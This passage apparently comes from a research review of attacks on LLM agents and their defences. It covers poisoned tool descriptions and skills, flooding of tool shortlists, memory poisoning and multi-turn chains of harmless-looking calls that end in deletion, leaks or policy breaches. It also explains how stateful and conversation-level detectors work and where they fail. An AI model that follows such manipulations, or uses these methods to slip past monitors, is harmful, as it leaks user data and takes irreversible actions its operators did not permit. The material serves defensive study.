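Other attacks on tool selection differ mainly in what the attacker wants. In *Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker wants private data. In ToolTweak, the attacker is a legitimate provider trying to take business from rivals. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) fills the shortlist with the attacker's tools so that the agent sees no others. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) targets skills, which are packaged abilities that a user installs in an agent.

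| Attack | Goal | How often the agent chose the attacker's tool or skill |
|---|---|---|
| ToolHijacker | Win one kind of task | 70% to 100%, depending on the model, tool collection and version |
| Attractive Metadata Attack | Obtain private data | 81% to 96% if the attacker knows the agent's field, 23% to 83% if not |
| ToolTweak | Gain market share | 34% to 82%, up from about 20% |
| ToolFlood | Hide every other tool | 95% to 96% on ToolBench |
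| Manipulated skill selection | Draw requests to one skill | 63.5% on average, up from 15.2% |

The figures can't be used to rank the attacks because the tests were so different. In Mo and colleagues' experiments and in ToolTweak, for example, the agent could already see all the tools, so the attacker only had to influence which one it chose.

Mo and colleagues gave each agent a fictional user's personal details and told it not to disclose them. The malicious tool had parameters for such details, and the agent often filled them in when it called the tool. The agents still completed at least 86% of their tasks when the attacker knew the agents' field, so a user might not have noticed anything wrong.

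One defence in the same study rewrites the user's request to strip out anything an attacker has added. It reduced the success rate of an overt attack, which used explicit commands, by 6 to 26 percentage points, depending on the model. When a covert attacker knew the agent's field, the results ranged from a 5-point drop in the attack's success rate to a 2-point rise. Adding rules about suspicious tools to the agent's instructions worked somewhat better against the covert attack, lowering its success rate by up to 7 points when the attacker knew the field and by 6 to 22 points when the attacker didn't.

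A tool's parameters may be a better place to look for this attack than its description. A weather tool with a parameter for the user's phone number is suspicious even if its description looks innocent. But some tools have legitimate uses for personal details, so a check would have to compare a tool's parameters with its stated purpose.

ToolTweak shows that overt praise can work better than a covert description. Sneh and colleagues compared descriptions generated by their ToolTweak method with a fixed, handwritten passage of praise and endorsements added to a tool's description. The handwritten passage did better on five of the six models. Grok 3 Mini chose the tool with the handwritten passage for 89% of requests, compared with 51% for ToolTweak, even though the ToolTweak figure comes from the best of several rounds.

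ToolTweak overtook the handwritten passage when the agent's model first paraphrased every description in neutral language. On Grok 3 Mini, the selection rate fell to 23% with the handwritten passage, close to an even share among five tools, but only to 33% with ToolTweak. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it dropped from 76% to 38% with the passage and from 74% to 63% with ToolTweak. Paraphrasing removes boasts easily, but it has to preserve what a description claims the tool can do, and those claims can also be slanted. An attacker who prepared for the paraphrasing recovered some of the loss, reaching 60% instead of 49% on DeepSeek.

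Jawad and Brunel's attack on the retrieval step leaves the model little choice in the selection step. On ToolBench, they added an average of 145 tools for each kind of task, about 1.2% of a library of 11,759. For 91% of requests, those tools filled all five places on the shortlist, so the model could only call one of the attacker's tools or none. In a separate test with 100 added tools, GPT-4o had only the attacker's tools to choose from in 89.4% of requests but called one in 84.8%, so it must sometimes have called no tool.

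Llama Prompt Guard, a classifier that Meta trained to recognise prompt injections, had no effect on these rates because the descriptions contain nothing like an instruction. Removing near-duplicates barely helped, since the tools were varied enough to pass as different products. The most effective measure was a limit of two tools per publisher on any shortlist, which reduced the attack's success rate to 41.4%, about what one would expect if GPT-4o chose at random from two malicious tools and three genuine ones. But the test assumed that the attacker had only one publisher account. An attacker with several could get around the limit, so it works only where accounts are expensive or hard to get.

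The attack on skills has stricter conditions, because the user must have installed the attacker's skill and also reuse a prompt that the attacker published, perhaps through an online prompt library. Wang and colleagues adjust the two texts to match each other, so that the skill appears to the agent to fit the request especially well. Neither text looks suspicious by itself, so a filter that scores each one separately misses the connection between them, much as a single-message filter misses an escalating conversation.

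In a direct comparison, explicit instructions to use the skill worked slightly better than the covert version, at 83.3% compared with 73.5%. But human reviewers blocked the explicit version in 91.4% of their judgements and the covert version in 2.9%. Five language models acting as inspectors let the covert version through 82.9% of the time on average.

The attack still had selection rates of 47.8% against Llama Prompt Guard and 46.9% against PIGuard, another injection detector. The two detectors also blocked 26.5% and 37.5% of unmanipulated inputs, respectively. Blocking the same shares of inputs at random would have worked nearly as well.

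### What carries over to newer models

The models in Shi and colleagues' main tests all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may be harder to steer. ToolFlood's targets included GPT-5 mini, from 2025, but results varied little between models. This is expected, because ToolFlood exploits the retriever, and a better language model doesn't fix a shortlist that contains only the attacker's tools.

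Li and colleagues tested 2026 models without attacking them. The models still favoured fuller descriptions and tools near the top of the list, so attackers still have preferences to exploit. How far they could exploit them is less certain, because the experiment turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it to a minimum. A model that reasoned at length might compare the tools more carefully, though it would still be comparing text that the publishers wrote.

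### A captured choice can look like good marketing

Sneh and colleagues compare the milder effects of their attack to search engine optimisation, in which website owners adjust their pages to rank higher in search results. Much of that work is legitimate. Similarly, a developer who clearly explains a tool's parameters helps the agent call it correctly. Li and colleagues' results suggest that agents will also choose the tool for more requests, and an attacker can make exactly the same edit.

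If an honest weather service and a malicious one have the same description, any check that reads only the description must pass both or block both. Telling them apart requires checking something else, such as what the tool's code does with the data it receives or whether the description is true. That takes more work than scoring a text, and a server can change its tools after someone has checked them.

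Whether a persuasive description is a breach might be unclear even after a full investigation, because ToolTweak's attacker can be a real provider with a working product. The user who asked about rain in Leeds may still get an accurate forecast. The main losers are the other weather services, which were just as good and now receive fewer requests.

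## When escalation is aimed at an agent's actions

An escalating conversation with a chat model ends in forbidden text, but with an agent it can end in a deleted file, a refund to the wrong account or a message to the wrong person.

A chat service can withhold a harmful reply before the user reads it. A tool call takes effect as soon as it runs, and some calls can't be undone, so an operator has to stop a harmful call beforehand. The agent's reply to the user may also be harmless. After a destructive call, it might say only that the clean-up is finished, leaving an output filter with nothing to flag.

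The harm can also lie in a combination of calls. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to compress an important document, then delete the original as a duplicate, and later delete all compressed files to save space. Each request is ordinary housekeeping, but together they destroy the only copy. The last call is harmful because of what the earlier calls did, however the user words it.

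### Three ordinary calls

Suppose a company gives its managers an agent that can read staff records, write summaries and send messages. A manager asks it to open an employee's absence record, then to summarise it in one sentence, then to send that sentence to the whole team with next week's rota. The record says the employee is having treatment for an illness that he has told only his manager about.

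| Call | Judged alone | Judged with the earlier calls |
|---|---|---|
| Read the absence record | A manager opens a record she is allowed to read | Private medical information enters the conversation |
| Summarise it | The agent shortens a text, and nothing leaves the system | The summary still contains the private information |
| Message the team | A manager writes to her own team, as she does every day | The private information goes to people who may not have it |

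The summary makes the disclosure harder to catch because the agent has replaced the record's exact wording, which a filter on outgoing messages could otherwise search for. A check on the sequence has to track where the summary came from so that it can apply the record's restriction to the summary too.

The order of the calls isn't enough to show whether a disclosure is improper either. If the manager sent the same summary to a personnel officer, the agent would make the same three calls in the same order, and the disclosure could be proper. The check must also account for who may see the record and who will receive the message. A check on the last call alone could work if it had those facts, so its effectiveness depends on how much information it keeps from the earlier calls.

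### Preset steps

*Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced MT-AgentRisk, a set of 365 harmful tasks for agents. Most came from existing benchmarks that state the whole task in one message. A language model rewrote each task as a fixed sequence of two to seven user messages, averaging 3.19. The agents worked with a terminal, a file system, a web browser, a database and the note-taking service Notion.

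An attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task, as judged by GPT-4.1, which agreed with human raters about 94% of the time. Compared with asking in one message, the sequences raised the success rate on all six models, by an average of 16 percentage points and by as much as 27 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate rose from about 37% to 51% on GPT-5.2 and from about 80% to 89% on DeepSeek-V3.2.

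Only 30.4% of the sequences divide a task into parts. The rest keep the harmful task whole and disguise it, for instance by giving a command an innocent name and later running it under that name. The two approaches worked about equally well, with success rates between 67.9% and 73.7% when the MT-AgentRisk team grouped the sequences by approach and by what they manipulated. The average rise of 16 points therefore reflects disguising the harm at least as much as splitting it up.

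In a further test on 70 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rate rose as the conversations got longer, even when the extra turns were simple, unrelated tasks inserted between the original turns. These tasks don't escalate anything or give the attacker another try at the harmful request. Perhaps the model is less likely to connect steps that are further apart.

### Chains of plausible calls

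STAC (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining) requires every tool call except the last to be harmless on its own. One language model plans a chain of two to six calls. Another runs the calls in a test environment and repairs any that fail, and a third writes an innocent user message for each call before the last. A planning model then has up to three messages to get the agent to make the final call, and it adapts each one to the agent's response.

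The STAC team produced 483 cases and tested agents based on eight models. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4.1 judged that the agent had fully achieved the harmful goal. The average success rate was 80.0% after the planner's first message and 91.2% after the third. Seven of the eight models ended above 90%. The exception, Magistral Small, seldom refused but sometimes could not carry out the task. The judge rated fewer than 2% of the attacker's messages as harmful.

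The researchers gave each agent an invented history in which it had already carried out the earlier steps. They argue that a real attacker could forge such a history, for example through a compromised account. Still, the 91.2% figure measures only how often agents took the last step once the others were in place. In a live conversation, the attack could fail at an earlier step, though probably not often, because those steps are meant to be unobjectionable.

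The chain was also less necessary than the headline figure suggests. On 390 of the cases, a single message with the same final goal and no invented history succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full attack. The researchers attribute the whole difference to the history, but the full attack also had up to three tries at the last step. On GPT-4.1 in the main test, the second and third tries raised success from 87.4% to 93.4%, so repetition may explain about a quarter of the gap.

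An agent that can see the whole sequence may still judge it badly. The researchers told a GPT-4.1 agent to weigh harms against benefits over the full conversation before every tool call. Attack success on the first try fell from 87.4% to 58.6%, but reached 86.7% by the third try.

### Customers who keep trying

In *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is a customer of an online shop who wants something the shop's policy expressly forbids, such as having a gift card reissued to a new email address without approval. Only the agent has the policy. GPT-5.6 Sol plays the customer, telling a plausible story and changing tactics whenever the agent resists. It might plead urgency or claim that another employee has already agreed.

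The benchmark has 2,852 tasks, of which 2,024 are attacks and the rest are legitimate requests. They all derive from 17 hand-written attacks and 23 hand-written legitimate tasks, so they are less varied than 2,852 separately written tasks would be.

An agent fails if it uses a forbidden tool or if the shop's records end up in an incorrect state. The second condition also covers an agent that resists the attack but then refuses a permitted alternative the customer asks for, so the failure rate is not quite an attack success rate. The table gives the rates for six models, with averages calculated from each model's published results.

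| Attack | Average failure rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Customer with no set strategy | 20.5% | 12% to 29% |
| Crescendo | 20.3% | 12% to 29% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 25.2% | 14% to 35% |
| TACT-Bench story | 39.3% | 28% to 48% |
| TACT-Bench story after an unrelated, honest request | 56.3% | 42% to 66% |

Crescendo did no better than a customer with no set strategy, perhaps because it builds on earlier text, and a request for a refund or a gift card provides less of it. The comparison somewhat favours TACT-Bench, because its attacks included a story written for each scenario while the others used general methods. But *Helpful to a Fault* also found that a multi-turn method designed for agents got them to complete more illicit tasks than methods adapted from chat did.

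The most surprising result is in the last row of the table, where the customer first makes an honest request, such as naming someone to collect an order, and then attempts an attack from a different scenario. This raised the average failure rate by 17 percentage points. Length doesn't seem to explain the increase. On two models, the failure rate was 39.9% for ordinary TACT-Bench attacks drawn out to a comparable length and 57.2% for attacks that followed an honest request. On two other models, repeating the policy just before the attack made almost no difference.

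Hashemi Rad and colleagues attribute the effect to trust and rapport, which is a loose description of whatever happens inside a language model. The result bears on the foot-in-the-door comparison, which left unclear whether earlier compliance mattered or only the presence of related text. Here the earlier help concerned a different subject and resistance still fell, so text about the forbidden subject can't be the whole explanation. The attack is also hard to catch with a detector that looks for gradual drift, because the customer changes the subject outright.

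The researchers also tried two checks on each proposed change to the shop's records. One applied fixed rules to the call and the database, and it lowered the average failure rate by 8.4 points. The other had a language model read the whole conversation, and it lowered the rate by 9.4 points. Reading the conversation added little, probably because the policy forbids the final action itself. In the absence-record example, by contrast, no rule forbids a manager from messaging her team.

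### Attacks through the agent's surroundings

The attackers in these three benchmarks are all users. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, include third parties as well. Their benchmark has 644 cases in 28 environments and covers five types of attack that develop over a long interaction. In two of them, the user persuades the agent to carry out a harmful task or leads it through a chain of harmless-looking calls, as in STAC. The others are prompt injections:

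- Objective drifting gradually changes what the agent is trying to achieve. For example, a shopping agent told to find low prices reads a series of product pages that nudge it towards a brand.
- Task injection adds a harmful task to the user's own, with an intermediate step that makes the addition seem relevant.
- Memory poisoning plants false user preferences in the agent's stored notes, where they can justify a harmful action later.

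In all five types, the attacker can adapt to what the agent does. Jiang and colleagues report that agents remain highly susceptible and that defences designed for single-turn attacks don't reliably stop these longer ones.

The benchmarks differ enough that a high score on one says little about the others.

| Benchmark | Who attacks | Is each step harmless? | Does the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
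| MT-AgentRisk | A user | Not always; many sequences disguise a harmful step | No, the messages are fixed in advance |
| STAC | A user who knows the tools and data | Yes, except the last call | Yes, while seeking the last call |
| AgentLAB | A user or a third party, depending on the type | Often, especially in tool chaining and objective drifting | Yes |
| TACT-Bench | A customer who can't see the policy or tools | No, the policy forbids the action sought | Yes, throughout |

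When the STAC team applied MT-AgentRisk's method to their own environments, their judge rated the prompts harmful in 27.4% of cases, compared with none for STAC. A single-message filter could therefore detect harmful content in some MT-AgentRisk attacks, but very little in STAC's.

An attacker who publishes a poisoned tool document usually can't revise it to suit each conversation. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested simple tool poisoning over a 20-round task and found that it became less effective as the task went on, and its success rate fell to almost zero on most models. Tests of a single tool choice, such as ToolHijacker's, can't reveal this kind of decline. But later methods are designed to persist, so a defender can't rely on a long task to weaken the attack.

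### A signal inside the agent's model

A conversation-level detector can also use the agent's internal representations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, measured how these representations change each time the agent receives a user message or a tool result. They found a direction, u, that separates changes in harmful runs from changes in harmless ones. Each new piece of context i gets a score for how far it moves the representation h in that direction, and the detector adds up the scores:

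rᵢ = (hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ) · u

A = Σ rᵢ = (h_latest − h_start) · u

The intermediate representations cancel, so the total depends only on the agent's starting and current representations. As with Corll's formula, several steps that are each below the alarm threshold can together exceed it.

Ordinary tool use also moves the representation, and these small movements can add up and hide an attack. Wang and colleagues corrected for this by removing from u the average movement in harmless runs and the main ways in which harmless runs vary. The correction mattered most on ASEval, a benchmark that inserts one or two hostile instructions into an otherwise normal task. It raised the share of attacks caught from between 7% and 40%, depending on the model, to between 60% and 85%, and the corrected detector raised no false alarms.

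In real agent runs on MT-AgentRisk, the corrected detector, which judges calls together, flagged every attack on all six models. Its false positive rate averaged 12%, ranging from 0% on one model to 28% on another. AgentSpec, a tool that checks each call separately against hand-written rules, never blocked anything on MT-AgentRisk because no single call broke a rule.

Each model's test had only 40 attacks, so despite the perfect detection rate, the true miss rate could be as high as about 9%. A near-perfect separation may also reflect some obvious difference between the harmful and harmless conversations, such as the disguises that most MT-AgentRisk sequences use. In a separate test on injected instructions, the direction flagged 98% of harmless instructions when they had the same wrapping as an attack. There it was mainly detecting that someone had inserted an instruction, whatever the instruction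 asked for.

On ActorBreaker conversations, which involve no tools, the uncorrected detector caught only 14% of the successful attacks on Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 92% to 100% on the other five models. It had caught every successful MT-AgentRisk attack on Qwen3-30B-A3B, so an operator who tested only on MT-AgentRisk would not have discovered this failure.

Detection was also much weaker when the agent itself chose an unsafe action, without an inserted instruction or a divided task. For the more capable models, the AUC was 0.65 to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. Disclosing the absence record is harder to detect than most of the test cases, because the manager's messages would be almost identical if she were writing to someone entitled to the information.

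Detecting an attack didn't always stop it, because the detector only added a warning to the agent's context. On MT-AgentRisk, the agents still failed to refuse 25% of the attacks, down from 84% without the defence. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model through an online service usually doesn't have.

### From test environments to deployed agents

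Most of these results come from simulations. STAC mainly uses programs that imitate a bank, a travel service and similar settings. TACT-Bench uses one simulated shop, with a language model playing the customers. A simulated customer can keep trying when a person might lose interest, but it may be less inventive than a determined fraudster.

STAC's attackers knew what tools and data the agent had, which few outsiders would. The STAC team then tested GPT-4.1 with live MCP servers for files and web browsing, where the attacker knew only how the tools worked and had to discover the rest. On 32 matched tasks, the full method succeeded 35.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% when the attacker improvised without a prepared chain. With so few tasks, the benefit of the chain could be anything from a few percentage points to about 40. The drop from 95.1% in simulation to 35.5% partly reflects different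 tasks and tools, but it shows how poorly a simulated success rate may carry over to live systems.

*Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (Zhu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that spread a harmful goal across several skills installed in the same agent. In one example, three edited skills gradually suppress a warning about a dangerous drug combination, although each edit has a plausible medical reason. These attacks succeeded in an average of 89.4% of runs across three widely used agent systems, OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex. But the researchers ran them in a sandbox and built the benchmark from attacks that had already worked. A real victim would also have to install at least two of the attacker's skills.

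*OpenAgentSafety*, which gives agents real tools such as a browser and a terminal, found unsafe behaviour in 49% of the tasks that allowed for it with Claude Sonnet 4 and 73% with o3-mini. These results fit the others but aren't fully independent of them. At least 140 of MT-AgentRisk's tasks come from OpenAgentSafety, and STAC's test with live tools also used OpenAgentSafety tasks. Wang and colleagues tested their detector on MT-AgentRisk.

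A deployed agent may also have safeguards that these tests leave out, such as limits on its permissions, a person who confirms deletions, or staff who read the logs. The STAC team acknowledge that they didn't test their attacks against monitors that inspect logs or compare the system's state before and after a series of calls. In the compressed-file example, the user is the attacker, so asking them to confirm the last deletion would not help, but a rule against deleting the only copy of a document would.

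Some evidence of the pattern comes from outside the laboratory. STAC cites a 2025 Anthropic report on an espionage campaign in which the attackers broke their work into small, innocent-looking tasks for an AI system. This confirms that real attackers divide up harmful work, but one campaign isn't enough to estimate how often they succeed.

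## Defences that read the whole conversation or check the action

In April 2024, soon after Microsoft researchers published Crescendo, the company described input filters that read the earlier conversation as well as the latest message. It reported that the extra context alone made its existing detectors significantly better at stopping Crescendo. Downloadable classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, can also judge a reply together with the conversation before it.

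Some detectors built for escalation keep a running record and update it at every turn. Others reread the full dialogue each time, which takes more compute but discards less information. Neither approach does much about a tool-selection injection, because the persuasive text is in a tool document rather than in anything the user or the model wrote. An operator has to address these injections by controlling which tools the agent can see and what those tools can do.

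### Three signals and a running score

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes a framework built around "conversational risk accumulation", in which several acceptable turns add up to an unsafe conversation. The framework tracks topic drift, accumulated disclosures and refusals that soften.

To measure topic drift, an encoder turns the user's opening purpose and a summary of the conversation so far into lists of numbers. The system then compares their directions:

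drift = 1 − cos(start, now)

Drift is 0 when the two point the same way and grows as the subject changes. Many harmless conversations also change subject, so the researchers don't raise an alarm based on drift alone.

To measure disclosures, the system records the people, organisations and places named in the model's replies. A person has six possible attributes: name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact details. Each attribute that the model reveals adds a weight, from 0.05 for public information to 0.35 for restricted information. The score is

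disclosure = Σ wₖaₖ² / Σ Wₖ

where wₖ is the weight revealed so far about entity k, aₖ is the share of its attributes revealed, and Wₖ is the weight of a complete profile.

Suppose a conversation concerns one person, whose name, employer and role have weights of 0.05 each and whose other three attributes have weights of 0.20 each. Once the model has revealed the name, employer and role, the score is 0.15 × (3/6)² / 0.75, or 0.05. If it also reveals the location and schedule, the score rises to 0.55 × (5/6)² / 0.75, or 0.51. The square makes the score rise steeply as the profile nears completion. The score is suited to detecting attempts to piece together someone's identity or movements, but it may miss a conversation about a drug recipe, which may not name any people or places.

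The system measures softening refusals by using keywords to mark each reply as a refusal or not. It fits a straight line through the recent marks and takes the slope, with its sign reversed, as the signal. If six replies run refuse, refuse, comply, refuse, comply, comply, the refusal rate falls by 0.2 per turn and the signal is 0.2.

A Crescendo conversation that never provokes a refusal produces a flat line and no signal. The signal may also come too late. Mishra and colleagues use a default window of six turns and estimate that detection takes at least a full window after refusals begin to soften. In the original Crescendo tests, most of the shortest successful conversations took fewer than five turns.

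The simplest version of the framework rescales the three signals and adds them up, with weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. A more elaborate version, CRA-Net, is a small neural network that also considers details such as the length of the reply and the verdict of any existing filter. It keeps a state h, a list of 128 numbers that summarises the conversation so far, and updates it with each turn's measurements x:

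hₜ = GRU(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

pₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b)

A GRU is a standard type of network for sequences, and σ turns the result into a probability that the conversation is unsafe. Because the state carries information forward, a small change in one signal can matter more if another has already been rising.

### How well the running score worked

In the existing CoSafe dataset, all the gradual attacks had three turns and all the other conversations had one, so a detector could separate them perfectly by counting turns. Mishra and colleagues therefore generated 1,200 conversations of eight turns each, half risky and half harmless, on matching topics. In the risky ones, the user split a forbidden request into fragments, wore down refusals or gathered facts about a person.

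These conversations came from a limited set of templates, so the researchers also had GPT-4o-mini reword them, then retrained and retested the detectors. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance. The false positive rates are for thresholds meant to catch 90% of attacks.

| Detector | AUC, original wording | AUC, reworded | Harmless flagged, original wording | Harmless flagged, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
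| Weighted sum of the signals | 0.598 | 0.569 | 66.7% | 72.5% |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 | 0.8% | 42.5% |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.919 | 0.919 | 29.2% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the transcript | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |

The weighted sum is barely better than chance. CRA-Net performs very well until the wording varies, which suggests that it had partly learned the templates. In the DA version, the researchers penalise the network during training if the type of attack can be predicted from its state. This made it more stable, but it still flagged more than one in six harmless conversations.

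GPT-4o-mini's perfect score suggests that the danger in these conversations is fairly easy to see when they are read in full. The researchers consider the model too slow and expensive to deploy, at one to three seconds and about $0.0003 per conversation. But at that price, screening a million conversations once each would cost only $300. Checking after every turn would cost more, and some operators can't send their users' conversations to another company.

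The researchers also ran a harder test, using types of attack that were missing from the detector's training. They added two more types to the collection, then trained CRA-Net DA on four types at a time and tested it on the fifth. The AUC was 1.000 for attacks that wear down refusals, 0.762 for attacks buried in long harmless text, 0.705 for attacks that set up a persona, 0.511 for gathering facts about a person and 0.259 for fragmented requests. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector tended to rate the harmless conversations as more dangerous than the attacks.

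Human-written attacks raised a different problem, which was choosing the threshold. On 750 three-turn attacks and 222 ordinary chats of the same length, CRA-Net ranked the conversations reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.919, without any training on human attacks. But at the threshold set beforehand on artificial conversations, it caught only 20.7% of the attacks, while flagging 1.8% of the ordinary chats. A threshold that caught 90% of the attacks would have flagged 16.2% of the ordinary chats, and the operator could have identified it only with hindsight.

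Mishra and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.492 for deployment, where they report that CRA-Net DA caught every attack and flagged none of 1,000 ordinary chats. This result is hard to accept as reported. At a lower threshold of 0.476, CRA-Net DA caught 90% of the attacks and flagged all 1,000 chats. Raising a threshold can't catch more of the same attacks, so the two recall figures are inconsistent unless they describe different data. The researchers also chose the higher threshold using the same 1,000 chats on which they report the false positive rate.

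CRA-Net raised the alarm with an average of 1.83 of the eight turns remaining, and CRA-Net DA with 3.65 remaining. The DA version also raised far more false alarms on the same conversations, 29.2% compared with 0.8%, so its warnings may come earlier partly because it raises alarms more readily.

The network takes 0.2 milliseconds to score an eight-turn conversation, but computing its signals takes 73 milliseconds per turn. That rises to 1.7 seconds at 128 turns because the code recalculates them over the whole history. Llama Guard 3 processed an entire eight-turn transcript in 84 milliseconds, so the running score saved little time. A version that stored its earlier calculations should be faster.

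An attacker who knew which three signals the system tracks could try to keep them all low. The researchers describe tests with attacks altered to evade detection, but report no results.

### Reading the full dialogue

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector, built at the security company Zscaler, that instead reads the text of up to 24 messages, counting each user message and each model reply as one.

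The usual way to read a long text with this kind of model is to compare every token with every other. If each of 24 messages has 256 tokens, the conversation has 6,144 tokens and each layer of the model makes about 37.7 million comparisons. Processing each message separately takes 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million. The detector saves work by doing this first and combining the results afterwards:

1. An encoder reads each message alone and produces a summary of it, along with a representation of each token.
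2. A second network compares the summaries, taking account of their order and of who wrote each message. It can therefore pick up a return to a subject that the model had refused to discuss.
3. The same network can look back at individual tokens in any message, in case a summary has lost an important detail.
4. The network combines the messages into one verdict, giving more weight to those it has learned to treat as informative.

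The last step takes a weighted average of the messages, Σ αᵢsᵢ, with weights αᵢ that depend on the content. An ordinary average would dilute the few messages that matter, as Corll's first scoring method did.

The training set contained 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks. The harmless half included conversations that resembled attacks in structure, for example by growing steadily more complex. The test set had 8,182 harmless conversations and 5,856 jailbreaks.

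| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full hierarchical model | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Same encoder, ordinary average of messages | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reading the last four messages | 36.2% | 3.4% |

The comparison with the ordinary average is the most informative because both detectors use the same encoder. Modelling how the messages relate raised recall by more than 16 percentage points and reduced false alarms. But the ordinary average still caught three quarters of the jailbreaks, so many of them must contain signs that don't depend on message order.

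The lead over Claude is less informative because the hierarchical model had learned from nearly 100,000 labelled examples what the researchers count as a jailbreak. A general-purpose model wouldn't have that advantage.

Hu and colleagues describe their test set as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, but the two sets have much in common. Both draw harmless conversations from the same four public collections. About 55% of the test jailbreaks are artificial, and they use strategies that also appear in training, such as gradual escalation and a sudden hostile message late in a harmless chat. The researchers removed conversations that shared an opening or ending with a training example, which prevents the detector from just recognising a copy but doesn't test it on a new kind of attack.

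The detector may also be weaker against some attacks than its overall recall suggests. It missed about 465 jailbreaks, and the test set contains 1,695 artificial escalations. If all the misses were among those, recall on them would be 73%. The paper doesn't break recall down by type of attack or report a result for Crescendo. It leaves attackers who adapt to the detector for future work.

The researchers also do not measure time to detection, which they define as the first message at which the score crosses the threshold. They measure only verdicts on whole conversations. The conversations they score leave out the model's final reply, so a service could in principle block that reply before the user received it. However, a conversation counts as a jailbreak if any reply is harmful, so an earlier reply may already have caused harm.

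### Other ways to follow a conversation

Ma and colleagues designed THRD to work without any training. It prompts a language model to rate the latest message from 1 to 5, to look for escalation in the history, and to check whether a reply could help someone cause harm. It then combines the current rating R with a warning score H from the earlier checks:

F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H

The history counts fully when the latest message looks harmless and not at all when that message has the maximum rating. For example, a message rated 3 would normally get a cautious answer. If the earlier warnings came to 2, the total would be 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, above the refusal threshold of 3.5. A steady rise over several turns adds a further penalty.

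THRD cut X-Teaming's success rate on HarmBench tasks from 86.7% to 1.6% on a small Llama 3 model, and from 100% to 4.0% on a small Qwen model. X-Teaming adapts to the replies it gets, which makes it a more demanding test than fixed conversations. But the researchers didn't test an attacker optimised against THRD, which they acknowledge might do better.

THRD seems to rely mainly on what earlier messages contain, not on their order. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the history before THRD analysed it, another attack's success rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama. However, rates this low make the effect of order hard to measure.

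The main drawback is delay. THRD took about 15 seconds per turn with the Qwen model and 22 seconds with the Llama model on a single graphics card, and spent most of that time rereading the history. Few people would accept that wait in an ordinary chat, though it might be tolerable before an agent does something irreversible.

In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) convert each message into a list of numbers, so that a conversation traces a path. They measure features such as the path's length and how directly it leads from start to finish, rather than whether a message looks harmful. They use these features to predict which attacks succeed in a dataset of 7,525 Crescendo conversations.

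The first classifiers reached an AUC of 0.991, almost entirely because of conversation length. Successful attacks stopped after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones always ran to the limit of eight. When the researchers used only the first six turns of conversations with at least six, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. That restriction also removed nearly 90% of the successful attacks, so the remaining signal comes from attacks that were unusually slow to succeed.

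With only two turns visible, the AUC was still 0.61. Llama Guard 4 had fallen to 0.49, about chance, with four turns visible, which Ozmen and Majumdar interpret as a weakness of filters that judge content. But every conversation in the data is an attack, and the AUC measures how well a filter predicts which ones succeed. A perfect attack detector would flag them all and score 0.5. Without harmless conversations, the study also can't measure a false positive rate for detecting attacks.

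*An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multiturn jailbreak on LLMs* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes G-Guard, which builds a graph connecting the user's messages through the things they mention. If an early message names a hacked company and a later one asks about "such breaches", the graph links both to the same subject. G-Guard also looks up the most similar question in a database of short questions labelled harmful or benign, then uses the graph to classify the latest message.

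Huang and colleagues report that G-Guard outperformed Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, another safety classifier, on all their datasets. They used ActorAttack to generate the multi-turn attacks from questions in two public benchmarks. G-Guard's database also included questions from those benchmarks, so it may sometimes have retrieved the same question an attack was built from. The database would help less against an attacker with a new goal.

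The systems differ in what they read and when they can act:

| System | What it reads | When it can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| CRA-Net | Measurements from both sides of the conversation | Once the model has written a reply |
| Hierarchical model | Up to 24 messages, ending with the user's latest | Before the latest reply reaches the user |
| THRD | The latest message, the history and the check on the previous reply | Before the model answers |
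| PsychoPass | The path of the messages, whatever their subject | Possibly after two turns, with weak accuracy |
| G-Guard | The user's messages only | Before the model answers |

G-Guard does not check the model's replies, which contain most of the evidence of the attack in a Crescendo conversation. THRD checks them, but only after the user has received them, so a bad reply counts against the user's next message.

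### False alarms, long chats and fresh starts

Jailbreaks make up 42% of the hierarchical model's test set, far more than an ordinary service would see. If 100 out of 10,000 conversations were jailbreaks and the measured rates held, the detector would catch 92 of them and raise 277 false alarms.

Those false alarms would affect some users more than others. About 1,400 of the harmless test conversations dealt with sensitive subjects or resembled attacks. If all of the detector's roughly 230 false alarms came from that group, its false positive rate there could be as high as 16%. Google DeepMind's probes had similar false positive rates on harmless security conversations. A nurse asking about overdoses or a security engineer asking about malware is likely to trigger such detectors more often than someone planning a holiday.

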